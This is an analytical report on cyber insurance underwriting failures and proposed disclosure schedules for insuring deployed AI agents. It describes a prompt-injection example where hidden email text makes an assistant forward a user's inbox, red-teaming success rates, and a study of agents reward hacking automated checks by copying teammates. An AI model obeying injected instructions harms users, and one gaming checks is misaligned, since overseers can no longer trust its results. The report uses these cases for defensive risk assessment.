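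Such inspections cost too much for most policies. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) puts average premiums at $10,000 to $25,000, so a $5,000 inspection would use up between a fifth and a half of the premium. Competition also discouraged inspections. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers knew of more accurate methods but kept to questionnaires because they did not want to upset clients.

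The questions on insurers' forms did not match security specialists' priorities. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared the questions on 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016 with two standard lists of security measures. One of the lists, from the Center for Internet Security, ranks measures by priority. It puts inventories of every device and every program on the network at the top, because a company cannot protect a machine it has forgotten about. None of the forms had a question about either inventory. Only one mentioned administrative privileges, which let a user change almost anything on a system, and only in connection with social media accounts. By contrast, 23 forms covered protection against malicious software and 19 covered backups.

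Insurers may have had reasons for these choices. A backup reduces the insurer's bill for restoring data, even though it does not stop an attack. Woods and colleagues also note that underwriters may have asked more technical questions in interviews. But interviews take time, and small firms were the least likely to get one.

Romanosky and colleagues studied a larger set of documents, the policy wording, application forms and pricing rules that US states require insurers to file with a regulator. They examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, and found 34 different questionnaires with a median of 26 questions. The longest had almost 70. Insurers asked in detail about the personal data the applicant held, but asked little about its computers and networks. When they asked about security policies, they generally checked only that a policy existed, not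 what was in it. Only one insurer asked how much the applicant spent on security.

Many of the questions on insurers' forms allowed only a yes or a no. One insurer asked, "Do you utilize firewall and intrusion prevention measures for your network and computer systems?" A company that protects only its head office could answer yes, and so could one that also protects its nine branches. As Schwarcz and Wolff note, the forms often don't record how a company has set up a safeguard, which can matter more than whether it has one.

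Later forms were longer but had some of the same gaps. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) examined 68 forms, nearly all issued between 2016 and 2022. It found that the forms covered the main security standards reasonably well in places, but included few questions about governance or about how the applicant would respond to an attack and recover from it.

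### How the answers affected the price

Insurers had little evidence for their prices. In 56 of the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied, the insurer explained to the regulator how it set its rates. One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another took its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because the policies had similar limits. Several looked at what competitors charged.

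The researchers also found 69 distinct pricing schedules. The table shows what determined the premium in each group.

| What determined the premium | Number of schedules |
|---|---|
| One flat rate for everyone | 15 |
| A flat rate adjusted for a basic hazard category | 4 |
| Size, industry, claims history and similar business facts | 11 |
| The same business facts plus answers about security | 39 |

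In 30 of the 69 schedules (43%), a company could not lower its calculated premium by improving its security, though an underwriter might still use judgement to adjust the price. The sample leaves out most of the specialist market, where insurers do not have to file their prices.

Even when insurers used applicants' answers to set premiums, company size usually affected the price more. A presentation by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues reproduces a schedule in which the starting premium rose from $5,000 for the smallest companies to $45,000 for the largest. It also reproduces a Californian insurer's adjustment for whether the applicant had a written information security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. Answering yes to both multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and answering no to both multiplied it by 1.10 to 1.20. On a $7,000 premium, the first applicant would pay $5,600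 to $6,300 and the second $7,700 to $8,400. Insurers multiplied several such factors together, so a company with good answers throughout could save a good deal. But a company could earn this discount by writing a policy and reviewing it every year, without becoming any safer.

Discounts for unchecked answers also reward applicants who exaggerate. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models an insurer that can audit policyholders after a breach to find out whether they had the security they claimed. The paper uses a breach frequency of about 1.5% a year for information firms and a median loss of $170,000. Insurers prefer to wait for a breach because it makes auditing much cheaper. If an audit costs $10,000, auditing only the policyholders that suffer a breach costs an average of $150 per policy each year, compared with the full $10,000 per policy for auditing every applicant.

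Waiting until a claim to check a company's answers deters exaggeration only weakly. On the same figures, if a company that lies is certain to lose its claim after a breach, it gives up an expected $2,550 a year (1.5% of $170,000). If the lie earns it a 20% discount on a $25,000 premium, it saves $5,000. A company that fears a very large loss will be more careful than this calculation implies, since the median doesn't reflect the worst cases. Still, many applicants would gain by lying even if the insurer caught every liar who made a claim.

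### A signed statement about multi-factor authentication

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. According to Travelers, ICS's chief executive and the person responsible for its network security signed a statement in the application that ICS used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access. MFA requires a user to enter a password and prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code sent to a phone. The policy began on 4 April.

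In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated the claim and alleged that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not its server. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers said it would never have issued the policy had it known.

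ICS did not contest the case for long. Insurance Journal reported that on 26 August ICS and Travelers asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past, present or future claim, and that each agreed to pay its own legal costs. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* says the court entered judgment for Travelers on that basis. Because the two sides had agreed on the outcome, no judge ruled on whether ICS's answer was false or whether the missing MFA was material. Brokers and lawyers often, and fairly, cite the case as a warning to applicants, but it sets no precedent on what such an answer means.

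The case also reflects poorly on how Travelers sold the policy. Hackers had already broken into ICS in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack MFA is meant to stop. ICS disclosed this in its application and said it had since improved its security. Travelers therefore had a specific reason to ask for proof, such as a list of the servers that required a second login step. With that list it could have declined the application or made MFA a condition of cover. Instead, it rescinded the policy after the May attack, which spared it the cost but came too late to prevent the attack. If ICS had installed MFA to meet such a condition, it might have avoided the attack, although neither report explains how the attackers got in.

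### A promise to keep every safeguard running

The dispute between Columbia Casualty and Cottage Health, a hospital network, concerned a longer list of answers. A breach in 2013 made thousands of patients' medical records public. In 2014, Cottage agreed to pay $4.125 million to settle a class action over the breach. Columbia then sued Cottage, arguing that it owed nothing for the breach.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes Columbia's two arguments. The first relied on an exclusion headed "Failure to Follow Minimum Required Practices", which removed cover for losses caused by a failure "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". The second was that the whole policy was void because Cottage had given false answers in a self-assessment. Columbia alleged, for example, that Cottage had claimed to replace the factory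 settings on its systems and keep up with security updates, but had done neither. It also argued that, under the policy's terms, a misstatement was enough to void the policy even if it was careless rather than deliberate.

A federal court dismissed this complaint in 2015 without ruling on either argument, because the policy required the parties to try to resolve the dispute out of court first. The $4.125 million was a settlement, not a finding that Cottage had been negligent.

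Columbia's exclusion would have turned every answer into a promise lasting the whole policy year. A hospital network with 5,000 computers that installs each update within a month will always have some machines that are out of date. If it describes its update procedure in the application, the insurer can point to one of those machines after a breach to deny the claim. Each safeguard an applicant describes adds another such promise, so the clause penalises the fuller answers that insurers should want.

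The Covington lawyers, who represent policyholders, warn of "post-loss underwriting", in which the insurer properly examines the application only after a claim is filed. They suggest limiting rescission to intentional misstatements, though applicants would then have less reason to check their answers.

### The ransomware losses

Insurers could tolerate poor questionnaires as long as claims were low. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its earned premiums that it pays in claims. Daniel Woods, who led the 2017 study of application forms, now works for the insurer Coalition. In the Team Cymru podcast interview *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*, he says loss ratios rose from about 10% in the late 1990s to a reported 130% or more at some insurers during the ransomware surge. An insurer with a 10% loss ratio makes money even if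 it cannot tell a careful applicant from a careless one, but at 130% it pays $1.30 in claims for every $1 of premium, before counting its own expenses.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers had not anticipated the surge of 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders in response. Trout and colleagues date the abrupt swing in premiums to 2020 and 2021 and partly blame earlier competition between insurers. When cover is cheap and plentiful, an underwriter who insists on multi-factor authentication (MFA) loses the customer to one who doesn't. They argue that if reinsurers or regulators had pressed all insurers to require MFA, it might have spread sooner and made the surge smaller.

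Even accurate and complete answers would not have given insurers enough information about ransomware, because they had designed their forms around an earlier risk, the theft of personal data. They asked how many records the applicant held and of what kind. Those facts help predict the cost of a data breach, since the company has to notify each person affected, but they are much less useful for ransomware, which can close a factory that holds hardly any personal data. Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers asked about two-factor authentication, the most common form of MFA, less often than about measures such as antivirus software and encryption.

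### Why insurers learned so little from breaches

Insurers should have been able to improve their questions by studying claims. If companies with a certain safeguard had fewer breaches than similar companies without it, the insurer could ask about that safeguard and give a discount for it. Romanosky (2022) proposed combining application and claims data to do this, because insurers did not know which safeguards worked best. But the insurer has to know which safeguards were running when the attack happened, and the lawyers who managed the response often kept that from being written down.

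A policyholder that discovers a breach calls the insurer's hotline, which is usually staffed by a law firm. A lawyer then hires technical investigators on the policyholder's behalf. In US lawsuits each side can demand the other's documents, and a report that blames an attack on outdated software would be very useful to customers suing the policyholder. But if the investigators work for a lawyer, the policyholder can argue that attorney-client privilege, which covers communications needed for legal advice, protects their findings. It can also claim protection for material prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Showing the findings to an outsider, including an insurer, may put these protections at risk.

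Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements to the victim of a breach, frequently refused to give insurers anything in writing about it, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a related study based on 69 interviews, found that insurers relied on spoken reports. When investigators did write a report, some lawyers suggested changes that obscured the cause of the breach.

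Insurers helped create this arrangement. They choose and pay the law firms on their approved lists, because a lawsuit can be one of the most expensive parts of a data breach. Secrecy may save an insurer money on the current claim. A written explanation of a breach would help prevent future ones, but much of that benefit would go to other companies and their insurers.

The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, but they cannot show how many later breaches those practices caused. Some of the people Woods and colleagues interviewed defended the system, saying that a fixed panel of firms with agreed contracts and prices saves time in a crisis. A panel can save that time even if its firms write down the cause of the breach. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of response work whether or not a lawyer directs it and, in return, requiring victims to disclose specific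 technical evidence.

### What improved, and how much it helped

After the ransomware losses, insurers began to insist on certain safeguards. By August 2022 most required MFA, according to Insurance Journal. Lockton, a broker, says underwriters had also come to look for safeguards such as regular software updates, backups kept separate from the main network and limits on administrative privileges. Insurers had almost entirely ignored the last of these in the forms that Woods and colleagues collected.

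Insurers also found ways to check some facts themselves. An outside scan uses software to look at an applicant's systems from the internet, much as an attacker would, and can reveal an exposed login page or an outdated program. Adriko and Nurse note that automated assessment tools have become particularly popular with technology-focused insurers. An insurer can repeat a scan during the policy year without sending another form. But a scan generally cannot examine systems behind the firewall, so it would probably have missed the allegedly unprotected server inside ICS's network.

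Cloud providers can fill part of that gap, because they hold records of how customers configure their accounts. Trout and colleagues report that partnerships with these providers have made it profitable for insurers to sell smaller policies. The records come from the system itself, so the insurer doesn't have to rely on a manager's memory or honesty. But they cover only what the customer runs with that provider, and a company may keep its most vulnerable machine in its own building.

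In 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, several large insurers founded CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and gives them the analysis. Pooling helps when each insurer has too few claims to see a pattern, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. If the files on 1,000 breaches don't state whether multi-factor authentication was on, combining them won't show whether it works. The demand for better data has continued, and in June 2025 the research organisation RAND proposed a federal repository of cyber insurance data (Livesay 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

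It is difficult to tell from loss ratios how far these changes reduced losses, because prices rose at the same time. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $130 million in claims has a loss ratio of 130%. If it doubles its prices, keeps the same customers and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 65%. The ratio also falls to 65% if prices stay the same and customers' new safeguards halve the claims.

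Many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled, which alone could have restored insurers' profits. The new safeguards probably also helped, since MFA makes a stolen password less useful, but the available studies do not show by how much. Researchers disagree even about whether insurers change what their customers do. Adriko and Nurse cite interviews in Sweden in which security professionals said insurers do impose requirements, but also cite other work that concluded the promised improvement was only theoretical. Woods and colleagues, summarising earlier research, found that insurers had little effect on preventing attacks and helped more with the response to them.

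### Rules for an AI disclosure duty

An insurer should ask where a safeguard operates and where it does not. It would have been better to ask ICS which servers an administrator could reach without MFA than to ask whether it used MFA. Similarly, a deployer could list the actions its AI system can take without a person's approval. The insurer also has to know how often an AI safeguard fails, because AI safeguards often work only some of the time. A server either requires a second login step or it doesn't, but a filter that is switched on everywhere might block only 97% of dangerous answers.

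An insurer needs evidence for the most important answers before the policy starts. To limit the cost, it can check only the two or three facts that would change its decision, and reserve further checks for policies with high coverage limits. Checking may be easier for some AI systems than for computer networks. An insurer can ask a customer service chatbot 1,000 test questions and count the bad answers, whereas a network scan finds only signs of weakness. But Trout and colleagues expect a deployer's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal, so a single yearly check is even less adequate than it was for cyber insurance.

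Answers should describe the facts on a stated date, and the policy should separately list the few safeguards the deployer promises to maintain. Otherwise insurers will repeat the problem with Columbia's exclusion and give applicants a reason to disclose as little as possible. The danger is greater with AI, because a supplier's model update could make a deployer break a promise to keep the system exactly as described.

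After an incident, the deployer should give the insurer a short written record of what happened and which safeguards were running, kept separate from its lawyers' advice. The insurer can then compare the record with the application. Trout and colleagues argue that AI incident data are less sensitive than cyber data, because a rate of false outputs neither helps an attacker nor identifies a customer. This is true of many AI failures, but lawyers kept breach reports out of writing mainly because plaintiffs could use them in court, and a plaintiff could use a known failure rate just as easily as a report about outdated software.

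Insurers also need a common set of core questions, so that none of them loses business by asking. Cyber insurers eventually agreed to require a few safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff see much less agreement about which AI safeguards work, so requiring the same ones of every deployer would be premature. Insurers could start by requiring every deployer to report the same facts in the same form, and pool the results from the first year. They cannot wait 20 years to pool them, as cyber insurers did, because AI claims data go out of date quickly.

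## What to disclose about the deployed system and its safeguards

A disclosure schedule is a fixed list of facts that every applicant reports in the same form, with evidence for the important ones. The first half describes the AI system and its safeguards, and the second covers test results and incidents. Insurers already ask for parts of the first half, but their questions are often too general to distinguish careful deployers from careless ones.

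### What insurers ask about AI today

Insurers that sell ordinary business policies tend to ask more about the company than about its AI. Kenneth Carmichael of the insurer CFC explained why in PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2* (2024), a podcast for professional liability underwriters. CFC cannot examine every AI tool a small business uses, so it looks for customers that understand the risk and have policies for managing it. It looks more closely at companies that sell AI products, including which industries they serve and how they train their models.

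QBE's *AI Governance Review* is also mainly about the company, with questions on leadership, communication, operations, design and monitoring. It is a voluntary self-assessment for existing customers, who receive an improvement plan, so it is weak evidence of what QBE asks applicants.

Insurers that cover AI performance examine the system itself. Alexandra Matthews of Munich Re told PLUS that its underwriters look at training data, performance monitoring and outside factors the policyholder cannot control. They care more about consistent performance than a high starting level. If a policy pays when accuracy falls below 90%, a system that stays at 92% is a better risk than one that averages 95% but sometimes drops to 85%. Armilla's underwriters price each system after a technical review and pay at most $5 million per model, according to the company's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*.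 FF News reports that every Armilla policy includes an independent certification of the system.

Two of Beazley's cyber forms, neither written for AI, contain ideas worth copying. Beazley opens the governance questions on one form by asking for a named individual. On the other, Beazley (2022) asks for answers that are accurate on the day of signing and a description of any changes the applicant plans to make during the policy period.

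Other forms repeat the mistakes of early cyber insurance. The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, a form for software firms, has a single yes-or-no question that covers building a model, adapting someone else's and renting one, so nearly every AI company would answer yes. Wallens and Gibby (2025), in *Questions insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, suggest more than 20 questions, including a useful one about the liability terms in supplier contracts. But many are so open-ended that an applicant could answer with a page of reassurance, and none is about what the system can do without a person's approval.

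Trout and colleagues do include that question in their July 2026 list. They would ask whether a system recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it, how open-ended its task is, and whether it works with other agents. They would also ask for details of its safeguards and the staff in charge. Trout's employer, the AI insurance company AIUC, would gain if insurers came to regard detailed technical assessment as essential. Still, the questions are obviously relevant to losses, and the co-authors include QBE staff, although they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The list leaves out the model version and the volume of use, which they treat as data for model providers to supply. It also does not identify which questions an insurer could skip for a harmless tool.

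### The model, its task and its workload

A hypothetical consumer lender uses an AI agent to answer borrowers' questions in 400,000 online conversations a year. In 60,000 of them, the borrower needs a new repayment plan. The agent sets up 48,000 of these plans on its own and sends the other 12,000 to staff for approval.

The lender should name the model and its exact version. If the system switches to a second model when the first is unavailable, the lender should name that one too. The insurer needs the model's name to track accumulation risk, and a brand name can mislead because two chat products from different companies may run the same model. The version matters because a new one may handle the same request differently. An export of the system's settings is good evidence because it also shows whether the supplier can change the version automatically.

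The risk depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both might use the same model and filters, but the likely losses are very different. The lender should therefore state what its agent is for, whom it affects and what it must not do. "Customer service" is too vague, because it could mean giving out opening hours or rescheduling debts. An accurate description can also become outdated if borrowers start asking which debts to pay first and the agent gives them financial advice. A breakdown of recent conversations by topic would show this change.

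Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, but the number of actions is a better measure. Suppose that 0.2% of the agent's 48,000 unsupervised changes are wrong and that each costs $250 to put right. The expected yearly loss is:

48,000 × 0.002 × $250 = $24,000

An equally large lender whose agent made 4,800 such changes would expect to lose $2,400. Monthly counts of these changes from the loan system are suitable evidence, but the number of conversations would be misleading because most conversations change nothing. Usage records can also reveal theft. Life Insurance International reports that QBE has introduced lower payout limits for cases where criminals break into a company's language model to avoid usage charges.

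### What the system can do alone

An underwriter needs a list of the tools an agent can use and the actions it can complete without approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, offers a useful measure called the "maximum completed effect". This is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

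One wrong repayment plan costs the lender only $250, but the agent makes 4,000 unsupervised changes a month. An update that made all of them wrong would cost the lender about $33,000 if staff noticed after a day and $1 million if they noticed after a month. The lender should therefore report how quickly it would detect a fault as well as what the agent is allowed to do.

The best evidence of an agent's permissions comes from the system that enforces them. The lender might write in the agent's instructions that it must never postpone a payment by more than 14 days. The model may not follow that instruction, especially if a borrower tries to persuade it to make an exception. If the loan software rejects any longer postponement, the limit holds whatever the model does. An applicant could truthfully describe either arrangement as "a 14-day limit", so the insurer has to ask whether software enforces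 the limit or the agent's instructions only state it.

### The rule of two

Access to private data and exposure to untrusted text are most dangerous in combination. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or email. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

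- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam, has access to the inbox and can send email. The owner can prevent it by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, by giving it no access to real data, or by having a person check each message before it goes out. If an agent needs all three abilities, Meta says a person must approve its actions or the owner must have "another reliable means of validation".

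An underwriter can check this more easily than a claim that an agent is secure. The underwriter can see in the settings which data sources and tools the owner has connected, and mark each one with the properties it adds. The list has to cover the whole session, because an agent may safely switch from one pair of properties to another. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files. Trout and colleagues also suggest using the rule to test whether the staff in charge of an agent understand its safeguards.

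The lender's agent has all three properties. It reads documents that borrowers upload, opens their loan records and changes their repayment plans. Staff approve only 12,000 of the 60,000 changes, so the lender relies on limits in its loan software for the rest. The underwriter has to judge whether those limits are reliable validation. They probably are if an instruction hidden in a document could at worst postpone the borrower's own payment by 14 days, but they would not be if the agent could redirect a refund to a new bank account.

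Passing the test would not make the agent safe in general. Meta warns that the rule does not deal with ordinary mistakes, invented facts or excessive permissions. An agent with only two of the properties could still tell thousands of borrowers the wrong payment date.

### Safeguards and the people behind them

Human review reduces losses only if the reviewers catch errors. The phrase "human in the loop" could describe a reviewer who stops 90% of the agent's bad decisions, one who approves everything, or a manager who reads a weekly summary. The schedule should therefore state which actions need approval before they take effect and how often reviewers reject or correct them (the override rate). A low override rate could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss them. The deployer can find out which by having a second person recheck a sample of approved decisions. Reviewers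 may also struggle to keep up with faster systems. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers may underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective.

The deployer should state what each filter blocks, where it runs and how it works. Trout and colleagues distinguish filters that try to recognise malicious text from designs such as CaMeL that keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions. An inventive attacker may get past the first kind. They want insurers to reflect this difference in premiums, and note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports.

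Logs help the deployer find and repair later errors, though they don't prevent the first one. OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started each task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it, and what changed. An applicant that says it "logs all activity" may keep only the conversations, or delete everything after a week.

Rollback means restoring an earlier state, such as the previous model version or a borrower's old repayment plan, but it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent. Shutdown involves both stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI points out that a stopped agent may leave behind a credential that another service can still use, while cancelling the credential does not stop work already under way. A dated record of a drill, with the time each step took, is better evidence than a written plan.

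The deployer should name the person responsible for the system and say what that person has the authority to do. A "head of AI" who needs a committee's permission to switch off a faulty agent is a weak safeguard. Underwriters can ask for an example of a deployment that this person delayed or stopped. The same person should sign the technical answers. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the policyholder lawyer David Halbreich explains that a risk manager can more easily vouch for a company's policies than for whether staff follow them.

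Finally, the deployer should list the outside suppliers that can change the system, see its data or interrupt its service. Contracts and notice terms are the main evidence, and many applicants will have checked little beyond them. Insurance Post's *QBE sounds alarm over supplier AI cyber exposures* reports that, in a survey of 400 decision-makers at British businesses, only 28% of companies audited their suppliers' AI systems. A long list may also make the suppliers look more independent than they are if several depend on the same model developer.

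### The lender's completed schedule

The lender might complete the schedule as follows, with every answer accurate on 1 December 2026.

| Item | The lender's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A rented language model, fixed at the version of 14 September. An older version takes over during outages. | Export of system settings |
| Purpose and users | Serves existing borrowers. It must not decide on new loans or give debt advice. | Task description; last quarter's conversations by topic |
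| Volume | 400,000 conversations and 60,000 plan changes a year; 2,600 conversations on the busiest day | Monthly counts from the loan system |
| Autonomy, tools and permissions | Alone, it can postpone a payment by up to 14 days or spread one missed payment over three months. Staff approve all other changes. | Permission settings in the loan software |
| Private data and untrusted input | Reads the logged-in borrower's record, messages and documents. It cannot open other borrowers' records or write to anyone else. | Access rules; list of connected tools |
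| Human review | Staff rejected or corrected 600 of 12,000 proposals. A recheck of 300 approvals found 6 errors. | Review log; recheck report |
| Filters, logging, rollback and shutdown | A filter blocks debt advice. Logs last two years. Staff check a sample of changes daily and can restore old plans. | October drill: 11 minutes to stop the agent and cancel its access, 4 hours to restore 500 test plans |
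| Responsible staff | The head of loan servicing can stop the agent without permission. A deputy covers nights and weekends. | Job descriptions; record of an update delayed in August |
| Outside suppliers | A model developer, a cloud host and a chat software company. The chat company's own support tool uses the same model. | Contracts, including 30 days' notice of model changes |

The lender could have given shorter answers that were also true. For example, it could have described the model by writing, "We use a leading enterprise AI platform." The insurer would not have known which model to add to its accumulation total, or that an older version takes over during outages. The fuller answer lets the insurer count both versions and ask whether the lender has tested the older one.

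The permissions answer in the table lists the two actions the agent can complete alone, and the settings show that the loan software enforces the agent's limits. An answer such as "The agent operates within strict limits" would have left out how large the limits are and whether the agent could ignore them.

"Trained staff oversee the agent's decisions" would be a poor answer on human review because it omits that staff never see 48,000 of the 60,000 changes beforehand. The better answer also lets the underwriter estimate what share of errors the reviewers catch. They approved 11,400 proposals unchanged, and the recheck found errors in 2% of its sample, which suggests about 228 errors among all the approvals. If the 600 proposals they rejected or corrected were all faulty, the reviewers caught 600 of about 828 errors, or 72%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only six errors,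 but the underwriter can see that review reduces these errors without eliminating them.

### Which systems need the full schedule

Few companies could complete nine detailed entries for every AI tool they use. Phillips cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of their business, and much of that use is unlikely to produce a large claim. For low-stakes internal tools, a short form with one line per tool should be enough. Each line would give the tool's purpose, supplier, model and approximate number of users, whether it handles private data, and who is responsible for it. The deployer would also confirm that the tool meets none of the conditions for the full schedule. Even harmless tools need a line, so that the form includes the inventory that early cyber forms left out.

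A deployer should complete the full schedule for a system that meets any of these conditions:

- It communicates with people outside the company, or influences decisions about them, and no employee checks each result.
- It can move money, make a commitment or change an important record without approval.
- It controls machinery, or software that the business depends on to operate.
- It has all three properties in the rule of two.
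- A single fault could plausibly cost more than the policy's retention before anyone noticed.

The lender's agent meets the first two conditions and the fourth. It also meets the last if the retention is $100,000, because a fault that went unnoticed for a month could cost $1 million.

Classifying systems as internal or customer-facing, the first item on Trout and colleagues' list, would put some tools in the wrong group. For example, only the personnel department uses a tool that ranks job applicants, but a biased ranking can harm thousands of people outside the company. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners makes a better distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, its form for insurers' own AI. Insurers give separate counts of the models that affect consumers and those with a material financial impact.

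Some systems will be hard to classify. If an employee checks each result but almost always accepts it, the deployer should treat the system as acting alone. The deployer should also assess tools together when they share a model and do the same job. Otherwise, it could avoid the full schedule by splitting one large system into ten small ones.

### Which changes to report during the year

OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new operating environment. Insurers need notice of fewer changes than a company's security team does. A workable rule would require the company to notify its insurer when a change makes an answer on the full schedule wrong and also either adds a serious new way to cause harm or raises the expected or largest plausible loss by at least 25%. The 25% figure is a judgement, and an insurer could set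 it lower for a policy with a very high limit. The table applies the rule to common changes.

| What changes | Report during the year | Leave until renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A different model, or a new version that the deployer has not tested on its own task or that performs materially worse | A new version that performs as well on the same tests |
| Purpose | A new kind of decision or a new group of affected people | Better wording in the agent's replies |
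| Volume | Unsupervised actions rise 25% above the stated figure | Smaller increases |
| Permissions | The agent can complete a new consequential action alone, or a higher limit raises the largest plausible loss by 25% | The agent loses a permission |
| Data and input | A new connection gives the agent all three properties in the rule of two, or access to a more sensitive kind of data | Another source of the same kind |
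| Safeguards | The deployer removes a listed safeguard, or one fails for more than a day while the system keeps running | A safeguard is off while the system is also off |
| Staff and suppliers | Nobody has authority to stop the system, or a new supplier can change it | A new deputy with the same powers |

The deployer should compare each change with the answers it gave at the start of the policy. Otherwise, many small steps could add up to a large increase without any notice to the insurer. If the lender's unsupervised changes grew by 10% three times, each step would be below the threshold, but the final figure would be 33% above the original, so the lender would have to report the third increase.

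Suppose that during the year the lender installs six model updates, edits the agent's instructions 30 times, sees conversations rise by 10%, and starts letting the agent waive late fees of up to $50 without approval. A clause requiring notice of "any change to the AI system" would produce at least 37 notices, most of which no underwriter would read. Under the narrower rule, the lender would send one notice, about the late fees, as long as each update passes its tests and the edits don't alter the agent's task or limits.

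The lender should report a change that it controls before making it. If a supplier makes the change, a reasonable deadline would be ten working days after the lender learns of it. The lender can avoid some notices by describing planned changes in its insurance application, as Beazley already asks cyber applicants to do. If the lender had disclosed the June change in December, the insurer could have priced it from the start.

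## What to disclose about test results and incidents

An insurer that knows what an AI system can do and which safeguards limit it still has to estimate how often the system will fail and how much the failures will cost. Insurers have too few past claims to estimate either, so for now the best evidence comes from tests and the deployer's own record of what has gone wrong.

### Four kinds of test

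Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test that underwriters can use. The table applies them to the hypothetical consumer lender, whose AI agent has 400,000 conversations with borrowers a year.

| Test | What the tester does | Example at the lender | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives many models the same standard questions | Looks up how often the underlying model invents facts | How the model compares with others |
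| Performance evaluation | Runs the whole system on its normal work | Simulates 3,000 conversations with borrowers | How often the system fails in ordinary use |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the system fail | Tries to get another borrower's records out of the agent | How bad a failure can be, and how hard it is to cause |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Breaks one part on purpose | Cuts off the main model, so that the older version takes over | Whether the other parts contain the fault |

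Benchmark results take little effort to get, because someone else has usually run the tests already. But benchmarks test the model without the deployer's instructions, data and filters. Two lenders that rent the same model would have the same score, even if only one enforced its limits in software. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments" and would use them to sort applicants and spot trends, rather than to price one deployment.

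The result of a red-teaming exercise depends heavily on the attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, includes a competition held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. An insurer should therefore ask who attacked the system, how long they had and what access they were given. It should also ask how many attempts an attacker can make in real use. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

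Fault injection is most useful where several agents work together, because agents that pass every individual test can still fail as a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks where an agent could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a cheat accepted and 34% among those that saw one rejected by an AI reviewer. The lender's single agent has no teammates to copy, but a company that runs a team of agents should plant a bad result in their shared records and report what the agents do with it.

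### What a test report has to state

An insurer can't tell from "Our agent is 99.8% accurate" whether the figure comes from a careful test of the live system or a short trial of a different one. The lender's report on its performance evaluation might instead contain these entries.

| Item | The lender's report |
|---|---|
| System version | The model version of 14 September, with the instructions, filters and software limits in use on 1 November |
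| Settings | The same reasoning effort, tools and data access as in live use |
| Number of runs | 3,000 conversations, each based on a different case |
| Choice of cases | A random sample of last quarter's conversations, with personal details replaced |
| Grading | A language model flagged possible errors, and two loan specialists checked every flag |
| All attempts | One full test. An earlier trial of 200 runs found an outdated fee table, which the lender corrected |
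| Failures | Six harmful errors, with transcripts: four wrong payment dates and two wrong fees |

A harmful error here means a false statement that would cost a borrower money if the borrower relied on it. The lender has to set that definition before the test, or it could decide afterwards that an unfavorable result was harmless.

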